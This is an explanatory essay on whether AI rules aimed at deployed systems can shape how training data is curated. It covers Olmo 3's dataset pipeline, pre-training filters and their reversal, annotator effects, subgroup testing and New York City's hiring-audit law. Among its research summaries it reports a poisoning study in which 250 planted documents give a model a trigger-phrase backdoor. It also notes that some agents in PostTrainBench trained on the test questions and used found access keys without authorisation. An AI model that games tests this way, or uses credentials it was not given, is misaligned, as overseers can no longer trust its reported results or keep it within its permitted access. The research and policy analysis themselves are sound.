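# Can AI Rules Aimed at Deployed Systems Reach the Making of Training Data?

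## What is data curation, and where do AI rules usually apply?

Data curation means deciding what goes into a dataset, and in what form, by collecting, filtering, labelling, mixing and documenting data. An AI model learns its behaviour from datasets, so curation happens early in the development of any system that uses the model. Many AI laws apply much later, when a company sells a system, somebody uses it, or it does damage. An open question in AI policy is whether such laws can change how data is curated, or whether governments need to regulate data directly.

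Data curation decisions are easiest to see in a single dataset. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes nearly everything about how it makes its Olmo language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the main dataset, Dolma 3, in enough detail to follow how it was made step by step. Dolma 3 uses largely the same types of sources as other open models. Most commercial developers publish far less, so outsiders cannot tell how closely their practice matches Ai2's.

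### From web pages to a training mix

Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public web pages and shares them for free. Ai2 used 104 of its crawls, up to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. Ai2's own crawler gathered another 238 million academic PDFs. It obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers should leave alone, and did not bypass paywalls, so it left out whatever publishers keep behind a subscription. Such limits can burden other curators more. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who build datasets with fairness in mind, and one had spent two years downloading material by hand to stay within the law.

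Ai2's software then discarded most of the web pages. It removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and every page that a language classifier did not recognise as English. About 38.8 billion documents remained. Removing exact copies cut that number by two-thirds, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The English-only filter has the clearest effect, since a model learns little of a language that its curator has removed. Personal information in the PDFs required finer judgement, so the team asked whether each type of document was meant for the public. A conference paper that named its authors and their employers could stay, while a bank statement with the same details had to be removed.

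Annotation means labelling, ranking or writing the examples a model learns from, and can be done by people or models. In Dolma 3, small classifiers did most of the annotation. One sorted the web documents into 24 topics and another gave each a quality score. Ai2 trained the quality classifier using chatbot conversations and a set of question-and-answer texts as good examples, and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones. Definitions of quality have side effects, and one curator whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed had seen quality filters remove African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it was not "perfect English".

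By this stage Ai2 had over nine trillion tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text) and wanted about six trillion. To choose the proportions, it trained many very small models, each on a different blend of topics and sources, and tested them all. It used the scores to fit a regression for each test task, predicting how a model trained on any given blend would perform. It then searched for the blend with the best predicted average, limiting how often any source could repeat. The chosen blend of web topics leaned heavily towards science, mathematics and software, and results on 13 of 54 tasks were worse than under the natural proportions. The choice of tests determined the blend, so when the team switched to tests that stressed question answering, mathematics or coding, the procedure returned blends that favoured those skills. The final mix is 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs,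 and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks combined. It includes about one in eighty of the original web documents.

Documentation records what the curator did. Its core is provenance, the record of where data came from, who made it, and on what terms others may use it. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends a datasheet, a standard form that describes a dataset, along with a note of the annotators' basic demographics and location. That note may be hard to require, because a curator who hires annotators through an outside company may never learn who they are. Zhao and colleagues heard of companies that withheld workers' identities and kept their pay confidential. Where nobody has kept records, an outsider may have to rely on a membership test, a method for judging whether a given item was in a model's training data.

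The last step is release, when curators decide whether to let anyone else see the data. Ai2 published the nine-trillion-token pool, a reconstruction of the mix it trained on, and the code, so the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists the base model's data as open and documented. Anthropic describes the data behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model of September 2026, as a "proprietary mix" of internet, public, private and synthetic sources. Openness also has a drawback for curators, several of whom could not tell, in the interviews, who was using their published datasets or for what.

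### Pre-training and post-training data

The Dolma 3 mix is pre-training data, the very large body of material on which a general model is first trained. Developers then use post-training data, which is smaller and more carefully selected, to shape the model's behaviour or fit it to a task. Between these two stages, Ai2 ran a stage it calls midtraining, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

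For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, the post-training data consisted of about 2.3 million example answers for the model to imitate, 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good answers. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues report for the whole run. The choices at this stage can be very specific. One set of 290 prompts concerns the model's identity. Filters removed answers that mentioned other developers and reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values". The latter was a concern because two Chinese models, QwQ and DeepSeek R1, had written much of the material.

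The distinction between pre-training and post-training data matters for regulation because different people control them. A firm that adapts a finished model chooses its own post-training data but cannot change the data already used in pre-training.

### How much of this work do models now do?

Models already write a large part of the data that other models learn from. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, sources that Ai2 marks as synthetic supply about 57 of the 100 billion tokens. No one ranked the answers in the 200,000 pairs either. The answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters counts as the better one, and the answer from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion counts as the worse one.

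Licence terms can shape training data before any statute does. Ai2 found that SwallowMath, a set of mathematics texts rewritten by Meta's Llama models, improved Ai2's own models, but its licence had restrictions. So the team made its own version with Qwen3, which worked slightly better.

During 2026, synthetic text spread through pre-training as well. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared ways of having models rephrase web pages and used the best of them to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models, most of which were trained on 22 trillion tokens, about ten trillion of them synthetic. For most of that synthetic text, the developers did not check mathematics solutions against reference answers or run the generated code. *It's All Training* (2026) pre-trained small models on synthetic data alone. Even then, a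 curator has to choose the seed texts that the generating model works from, and Wikipedia is a common choice.

A regulator would want to see different things depending on whether people or a model produced the data. For human labels, *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) places the regulatory burden on matters such as whether annotators agree and whom they represent. For model-made data, the burden is mainly to trace the model that produced it, including that model's biases.

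AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, have also begun to choose training data. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a pool of 665,000 training examples for a model that handles images and text. The agents had to pick 10,000, train the model on them, check the scores and try again. Within ten rounds, they roughly matched human researchers' published selection methods. But they mostly adjusted proportions and length limits, and seldom tried a different kind of method unless their instructions required it.

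Agents are weakest at repeated revision. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) had four agents design training data for six benchmarks. The agents improved on their first valid attempt in 58% of cases, but 78% of the searches that continued past their best result ended with a worse one. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had agents search the public repository Hugging Face for data covering five subjects at once. The best agent raised scores by an average of 2.3 points, but mathematics scores fell by more than four points on two of the three base models. Two runs of the same agent shared 24% of their chosen datasets, while runs of different agents shared only 7%, so choosing an agent is itself a curation decision.

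*PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one processor to do the whole job of post-training. In March the best agent scored 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official versions of the same models. By November *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reported 36.5% for an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the base models, where the official version scored 44.8%. The two results cover different sets of models, so they give only a rough measure of progress. A regulator would be more interested in how some agents in the March tests got their data. A few trained on the test questions, and some used access keys they had found to generate synthetic data without authorisation. No person chose to do that, although people chose the target score and set the limits the agents worked within.

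### Who is involved, and where can a rule apply?

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) maps the supply chain of AI data from the people who write posts and articles to the companies that train on them. The chain has six roles when the firms and institutions further along it are included.

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data producer | Creates the original material | A journalist, a forum user |
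| Dataset curator | Builds a dataset, whether or not it trains a model | Common Crawl, Ai2 |
| Data vendor | Sells data or annotation to model developers | Scale AI, Surge AI |
| Model developer | Trains a model | Anthropic, Ai2 |
| Downstream developer | Adapts someone else's model or builds a product on it | A maker of customer-service chatbots |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system in its own work | A hospital, an employer |

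One company may fill several of these roles. For Claude 4, Anthropic ran its own web crawler, bought data from third parties, hired labelling services and contractors, used data from users who had opted in, and generated more data itself, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. A supplier can also make curation decisions. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from Surge AI, that listed which websites gig workers should use or avoid while helping to train Claude.

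A rule can apply at any of five points along this chain. It can govern the data itself, such as by limiting what a curator may collect. It can govern the model, for instance by requiring safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers a similar trigger based on data, under which training on very large or sensitive datasets would bring reporting duties, but predicts that synthetic data will make this method less effective. A model deletion order, which is a legal order to destroy a model because it was trained on unlawfully obtained data, also applies at this point.

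The third point is sale, where much of the EU AI Act applies. The Act places most of its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those in listed sensitive uses or regulated products. Separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. The two remaining points are use, where a rule might require a hospital to keep a doctor in charge of an AI diagnosis, and harm, where somebody has to pay compensation.

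A downstream rule is triggered by the sale, use or effects of an AI system. Under US employment discrimination law, for example, an employer that screens applicants with a discriminatory tool can be liable for the outcome, whatever data the tool learned from. A data rule applies to how people collect, label, select, document or share data for training. For example, California's AB 2013 requires AI companies to disclose the sources and owners of their datasets, among other things, as Johnston explains in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*

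Some rules fit both definitions. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a completed form describing the kinds of data used in the model, and it gives the date the model entered the EU market. The duty to complete the form concerns data, but putting a model on the market triggers it, so a curator who publishes a dataset without marketing a model does not have to fill it in.

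The case against relying on downstream rules is that data choices do much to settle how a model behaves, but these rules bind those who sell or use the finished system, who often did not make the choices and cannot see or reverse them. By the time a harm appears, the dataset may have gone into many other models. On this view, a government that wants better data must regulate how data is made. Hausenloy and colleagues, whose main concern is catastrophic risk, add that filtering a dataset removes a danger before training, whereas tests of a model come afterward. They also concede that data is easy to copy and hide, which makes any data rule hard to enforce. Defenders of downstream rules can answer that a company that stands to lose sales or pay damages has good reason to repair its data, and will usually know better than a legislator how to do it.

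The strength of that answer depends on which company is involved, because "developers" covers three groups in different positions. A dataset curator makes the early choices but may never sell anything that a downstream rule covers. A model developer that sells its own model both chooses the data and faces the rule, so market pressure affects its data choices most directly. The downstream developer is the most exposed, since it may have to answer for the product while knowing little about the underlying data. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that it can also add to a model's risks by modifying it.

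## How much do data choices determine what a model does?

People who argue for regulating data directly assume that data choices strongly affect how a model behaves. The cleanest test is to train two models that differ only in their data and compare them. Until recently, few researchers could afford to do this with large models, so most earlier evidence came from developers' accounts of projects that had gone wrong.

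Sambasivan and colleagues (2021), in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, collected the best known of these accounts. The researchers, then at Google, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building systems for fields such as health, farming and conservation. They introduced the term "data cascades" for data problems that compound and do damage later in a project. They found that 92% of the interviewees had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The most common cause, at 54.7%, was that conditions in the physical world differed from those in the training data. For example, one model for detecting eye disease was trained on clean images and failed on images with specks of dust. The interviews show that developers often blamed data for failures, but they don't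 show how the same systems would have behaved with better data.

### What does a model lose when a curator removes a subject?

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing a dangerous subject from the training data would keep a model from learning it. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the team removed documents about biology that might help somebody build a weapon. The strictest filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

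The researchers then gave the models public exam questions that test related but fairly harmless knowledge. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They also scored below the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. The filtered models showed no overall loss on 53 subjects outside biology or on tests of common sense and reading. All the models handled only text, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size, so the result may not carry over exactly to commercial systems. Exam questions are also a rough measure of the ability to do harm.

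The filter caught nearly every hazardous document, but more than half of what it discarded was harmless. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put its recall at 98% and its precision at 44%.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a similar experiment with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared discarding whole documents with cutting only the medical words and phrases. With either method, the largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Cutting words slightly reduced their knowledge of biology and had no measurable effect on more distant subjects. Filtering also had more effect on larger models. An unfiltered model could match the largest word-filtered model on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the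 training computation, and the largest document-filtered model with about one-thirtieth.

The same approach also works on models that do not handle language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained some models on the amino acid sequences of proteins including those from viruses, and others with the viral proteins removed. They tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, and predictions for several other virus families hardly changed.

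Small gaps in a filter can undo much of its effect. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish while trying to keep it from learning Spanish. Its Spanish improved quickly once the filter missed even a few Spanish stories. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, surprisingly learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. A curator who wants to keep a subject out of a model therefore has to find nearly all the text about it, and a more thorough search is likely to remove more useful text too.

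### What brings filtered knowledge back?

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the file that contains its parameters), anyone can train the model further. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the safeguards that developers add after pre-training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly broke those safeguards but did not restore the knowledge that filtering had removed.

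Research from late 2026 makes filtering look less durable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the text used to train models of up to about one billion parameters. After retraining on roughly 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one. Pushing the model away from medical text at regular intervals during pre-training raised the figure about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens. Part of the gap between these numbers and 305 million probably comes from what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which may recover sooner than the ability to answer exam questions.

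Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance on viral proteins with at most about $80 of computing time, with a small loss on other proteins. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had suitable text to train on.

That condition may be expensive to meet. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the documents they used in their attacks, along with the accompanying exam questions, cost their makers more than $200,000. Text about real weapons might be even harder to assemble. Protein sequences, by contrast, are available in public databases. So a filter's durability depends heavily on whether someone else can easily collect what the curator removed.

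Supplying the missing information may make retraining unnecessary. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, though they lacked the knowledge to answer unaided. A model with a search tool could similarly look up missing facts, but the researchers add that where a search would find the information, a person could usually search without the model. One of the post-training safeguards stopped models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. *Position* (2026), an essay on how governments could use alignment methods for censorship, also names later training and supplied context as the two ways to restore information missing from pre-training.

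### How few documents can alter a model?

Filters remove documents in bulk, but a much smaller number can change a model if somebody writes them for that purpose. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many are needed. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included a few planted documents. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

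Planting 250 documents in the training data was enough to alter models of every size tested, while 100 was too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to alter, since they train on more text. When the team planted examples in fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests, the number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

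Gibberish is easy to notice and not very dangerous, and the largest runs do not show that 250 documents could cause a subtler change or affect a much bigger model. Further training on clean data also weakened a related effect, though slowly. But the result is evidence against judging a dataset by its proportions, because a source that supplies a tiny fraction of the text can still affect the model. Ordinary tests of the finished model may miss the change because it appears only with the right phrase.

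### Whose judgements and language does a model learn?

Annotators' backgrounds seem to have a smaller effect. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on topics related to gender. They fine-tuned seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants raised scores for emotional awareness by about five points, as did training on ratings from White rather than Black participants. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers and matched expert judgements 85% of the time.

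How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than who did the rating. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when the researchers took a majority vote and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings. Part of that gap may come from having less data, because requiring unanimity discards most of the ratings. A five-point scale also reduced the score more than a two-way choice did, by 0.242 compared with 0.198. A company could therefore recruit a broad group of annotators and still lose much of the benefit when it combines their answers.

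Other researchers have found no clear effect of background. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters made about 23,000 judgements on which of two actions was preferable in a described situation, and their tendencies were consistent across demographic groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained models to predict how individuals would perceive a text and found no relevant association with the annotators' background, though it cites several studies that did find one, on subjects such as hate speech. The subject may explain some of the disagreement, since background could matter more when people judge remarks about gender or race.

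One curator told Zhao and colleagues that filters discard minority dialects, and two other studies offer firmer evidence. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a widely used web dataset whose makers had dropped every page containing a word on a blocklist. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 newer filters, which use models instead of word lists, on equal samples of web text in African American Language and White mainstream English. Most were more likely to keep the text in White mainstream English.

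Both teams used software to guess the dialect of a text, which introduces some error. They also measured how much dialect text was lost from datasets, but did not train models to test the effects. The experiments with Spanish and medicine suggest that a model will be worse at a dialect that is rare in its training data. Later training could correct some of this weakness, but a firm adapting the model would need to notice it and have enough text in the dialect.

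### What can later training change?

Filtering pre-training data works less well for controlling a model's behaviour than for limiting its factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with two other 2025 experiments, led by Maini and by Li, that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a curator can remove, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with a harmful request requires no specialised facts. They also suggest that a model may need some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

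The effect of later safety training also depended on how the curator had filtered the data. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. When they had removed only medical words from the training data, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. When they had removed whole medical documents, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

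Pre-training text can influence a model's general tendencies too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score, a measure of unwanted behaviour, from 45% to 9%, while documents about badly behaved AI increased unwanted behaviour. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

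*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a model that finished pre-training on 500 million tokens of safety text with one that finished on the same amount of web text. Both then went through the same post-training. The safety text reduced the later erosion of refusals from 51.2 to 35.7 on one test of unsafe requests, and from 11.8 to 7.2 on another. Most of the benefit remained after a single pass through the safety text. So when a firm post-trains another company's model, the results will depend partly on text that the other company chose.

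Skills that overlap with ordinary abilities are difficult to remove. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Most of the improvement over the predecessor remained, probably because much of it came from better programming in general. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models differ mainly in post-training, so this did not test pre-training filters.

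### Can anyone trace a behaviour to particular examples?

Data can cause a behaviour even when nobody can tell which data did it. Filters usually look for text about a subject, but Rathi and Radford note that some examples improve a skill without containing any of the relevant knowledge, so a search by content will miss them. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about biological threats, hoping to suppress the subject further, but the filtered models' test scores often went up. They think the documents may have helped the models guess answers without learning correct facts, though they did not establish this.

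An effect called subliminal learning is even harder to detect by inspecting the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers instruct one model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard anything that is not a number, then fine-tune a second model on what remains. The second model sometimes names cats as its favourite animal, although its training data never mentions them.

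Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was fragile. It depended on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. In one experiment, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, but only to 12.9% when it had none. Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of what models do. It could still be a problem for firms that use LoRA to train models on text written by another model, and reading that text would not be an adequate check.

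### Which properties do data choices settle?

Pre-training data most affects a model's specialised knowledge and which languages and dialects it handles well. Even in these areas, the effect of leaving material out lasts only until somebody supplies it. Refusals, tone and willingness to help depend more on post-training, although pre-training data affects how well post-training works. Hacking ability is harder to limit by removing a subject from the data, because it draws on programming ability that developers want to keep.

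Post-training also involves choosing data, so its effects are consistent with the premise that data shapes behaviour. A firm that adapts a model can use post-training to change a good deal of how the model responds to customers, but it can do much less about a planted behaviour it has no reason to look for.

Data choices alone cannot determine whether a system will work where people use it. The clean images used to train the eye-disease model might have been adequate for a clinic with clean equipment, and nobody could have judged them without knowing where the model would be used.

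## Can a rule on deployed systems change how data is curated?

A rule on deployed systems can affect data curation by making bad data expensive for whoever sells or uses the system. But someone first has to notice a problem in the finished system, trace it to the data, and have enough money or bargaining power to get the data changed.

### How can the pressure reach a curator?

Liability is the most familiar route. A company that expects to pay damages if its system injures someone has a reason to spend money on data beforehand. Under a rough test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the possible loss multiplied by its probability. If better images cost $100,000 and would prevent a one-in-ten chance of a $2 million loss, a careful company buys them. Liability has this effect only if injured people find out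 that an AI system was involved and can show that it caused their loss. The company they sue must also be able to change the data or recover money from whoever can.

Governments can also require companies to test a system for accuracy or bias. This will change how data is curated only if the test measures something the data affects, failing has consequences for the company, and improving the data is cheaper than the other ways of passing. A company could instead adjust the system's settings, block some of its answers, or train it on the test questions, as a few agents did in *PostTrainBench*.

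Buyers can put conditions in their contracts. A hospital might demand a promise that the training data included patients like its own, a right to inspect the records, or compensation if the data turns out to be unlawful. It needs enough bargaining power to get such terms and enough expertise to know which ones to ask for. A large hospital group might manage this, but a small clinic usually has to accept the seller's standard terms. The seller then needs matching promises from its own suppliers, which it often can't get for free datasets because their licences commonly disclaim responsibility for defects.

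Procurement works in a similar way, except that a government can set the same conditions for every bidder. The government's influence depends on how much of the market it buys and whether its staff can check what bidders tell them. A national health service that buys most of a country's diagnostic software can get suppliers to accept more conditions than a city buying one chatbot can.

Finally, a regulator can keep a product off the market until its maker shows that it works. This is harder to avoid than a restriction on training. Castro (2026), in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, warns that developers will move to more permissive countries if a government limits what they may train on. Moving helps less against a rule on sales, because a company that wants to sell in the regulated market has to comply wherever it trained the model. However, the market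 must be valuable enough to justify the expense of complying, and the regulator must be able to detect the defect before approval. The EU AI Act addresses data directly by attaching data-quality duties to the sale of high-risk systems.

### What can a test of the finished system reveal?

Consider an invented example. A company sells a classifier that examines photographs of skin and flags possible cancers. A regulator requires it to find at least 85% of them. The test uses photographs of 1,000 cancers, with these results:

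| Patients | Cancers | Found | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Darker skin | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 88% |

The classifier passes, although it misses cancers on darker skin three times as often. So few of the test patients have darker skin that their detection rate could fall to 40% and the overall rate would still be 85%. A subgroup test, which gives a separate result for each group, shows the gap. If the 85% minimum applies to every group, the classifier fails.

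Subgroup tests need good test data. With 100 cancers on darker skin, a measured rate of 70% is consistent with a true rate of about 61% to 79%. With 20 cancers, the range would be roughly 50% to 90%, too wide for the regulator to learn much from. A testing rule can therefore create demand for more varied test data even if nobody changes the training data.

The company's cheapest response to failing is probably to change the decision threshold, which leaves its training data unchanged. The classifier gives each photograph a score and flags any score above the threshold, so a lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more harmless marks. Suppose the test includes 1,000 harmless marks on darker skin, of which the classifier wrongly flags 100. The company lowers the threshold for darker skin until the classifier finds 90 of the 100 cancers, 20 more than before, and passes the test.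 False alarms then rise to about 300, if the scores for cancers and for harmless marks follow bell curves of equal width. Many of the 200 extra false alarms would lead to a biopsy, but some doctors would accept this, since a missed cancer can kill.

Moving the cutoff only trades missed cancers for false alarms, or the reverse. To find 90 cancers with no more than 100 false alarms, the classifier has to get better at telling cancers from harmless marks. That may well take more photographs of darker skin, or more accurate labels on the existing photographs. So a regulator that wants to influence the data should limit both missed cancers and false alarms in each group.

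Even then, the company could avoid the subgroup test by labeling the classifier as suitable for lighter skin only, which would leave darker-skinned patients without a product. Whether that is better than a product that misses 30% of their cancers depends on what care they would otherwise receive.

### Where does the pressure fail?

The deployer usually cannot see the training data. A clinic that notices too many missed cancers might blame the lighting, the camera or its own staff, and it cannot check whether the training set contained enough images of dark skin. Firms that adapt models have a similar problem. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, they may be unable to identify the risks of their own changes without more information about the underlying model, while the original developer cannot predict every change others will make.

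Proving that data caused a failure is harder still. Few claimants could afford to train a second model on different data for comparison. Some claims don't require such proof. Under US employment discrimination law, for example, an employer can be liable for the outcome alone. But an employer that loses such a case and wants the model developer to share the cost may have to show that the developer did something wrong, and the developer holds most of the records.

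When one model serves thousands of uses, one customer's complaint may not be enough to justify changing the training data. Regulators also look at only some of those uses. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent bias audits examine important decisions such as hiring and child protection, and that regulations likewise target specified applications. A model that handles a dialect badly might cause small annoyances in many conversations without producing a case that a regulator or court would take up.

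Retraining also takes time and money. Post-training is usually much quicker than pre-training, so a developer that discovers a problem late has a strong reason to fix it in post-training rather than change the pre-training data. This can work well for problems with refusals or tone, but it is less suitable for weak performance in a language that was rare in the pre-training data. A rule on deployed systems is therefore likely to affect post-training data first, and pre-training data only when the developer builds its next model.

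Some wrongs in making training data don't affect how a system behaves. A company could train two copies of the skin classifier on identical photographs and labels, but obtain the patients' consent and pay the annotators fairly for only one of them. The two classifiers would perform identically, so no test of accuracy or bias could tell them apart. Privacy and copyright suits can address some of these wrongs, but they depend on how the company obtained the data, not on how well the product works.

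### What has New York City's hiring law achieved?

New York City has one of the longest-running downstream testing rules. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit of each tool every year, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The requirements took effect in July 2023.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. That is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that US federal agencies use as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool. Any pressure to improve the ratio must come from publicity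 or from lawsuits under other laws.

The measure can also miss bias. For tools that give candidates a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on the law's statistics, argues that this overlooks differences elsewhere in the range, and finds such a failure in data from a real recruitment tool. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1, even when men have all the scores in the top tenth and the employer interviews only them.

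Auditors have a lot of discretion over how to collect evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to a tool, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An auditor can calculate impact ratios from past hiring results without learning anything about the training data. These ratios can show the vendor that its tool favours one group, but not whether the data, the cutoff or the mix of applicants is responsible.

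*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search of 391 employers that found only 18 published audit reports. The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers their tools. They also note that the audits measure only differences by race and gender, so a tool that screened out disabled applicants could still get a perfect result. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law applies only when a tool plays the predominant role in a decision, so an employer can avoid it by giving that role to a human manager.

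Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised improvements.

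A vendor has little reason to change its training data when its customers seldom publish an audit and rarely face a penalty, though no one can tell from counts of published audits whether any vendor has done so. The state bills that Fisher Phillips describes would put more direct pressure on vendors because they would let applicants sue the companies that made or sold a tool, as well as the employer.

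### What did Colorado keep and drop?

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have connected important decisions about people, such as those about jobs and loans, much more closely to the data behind them. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers of AI systems used for these decisions to document how they governed their training datasets, how they checked whether their sources were suitable, and what they did about possible biases. A developer that had never examined its data would have had nothing to document. Deployers would have had to assess the system's impact every year, which would have given them a legal reason to ask developers about their data.

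The law never took effect. Businesses objected to its complexity, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In April 2026 the US Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to the National Law Review. The court paused enforcement that month, and the governor signed a replacement law in May.

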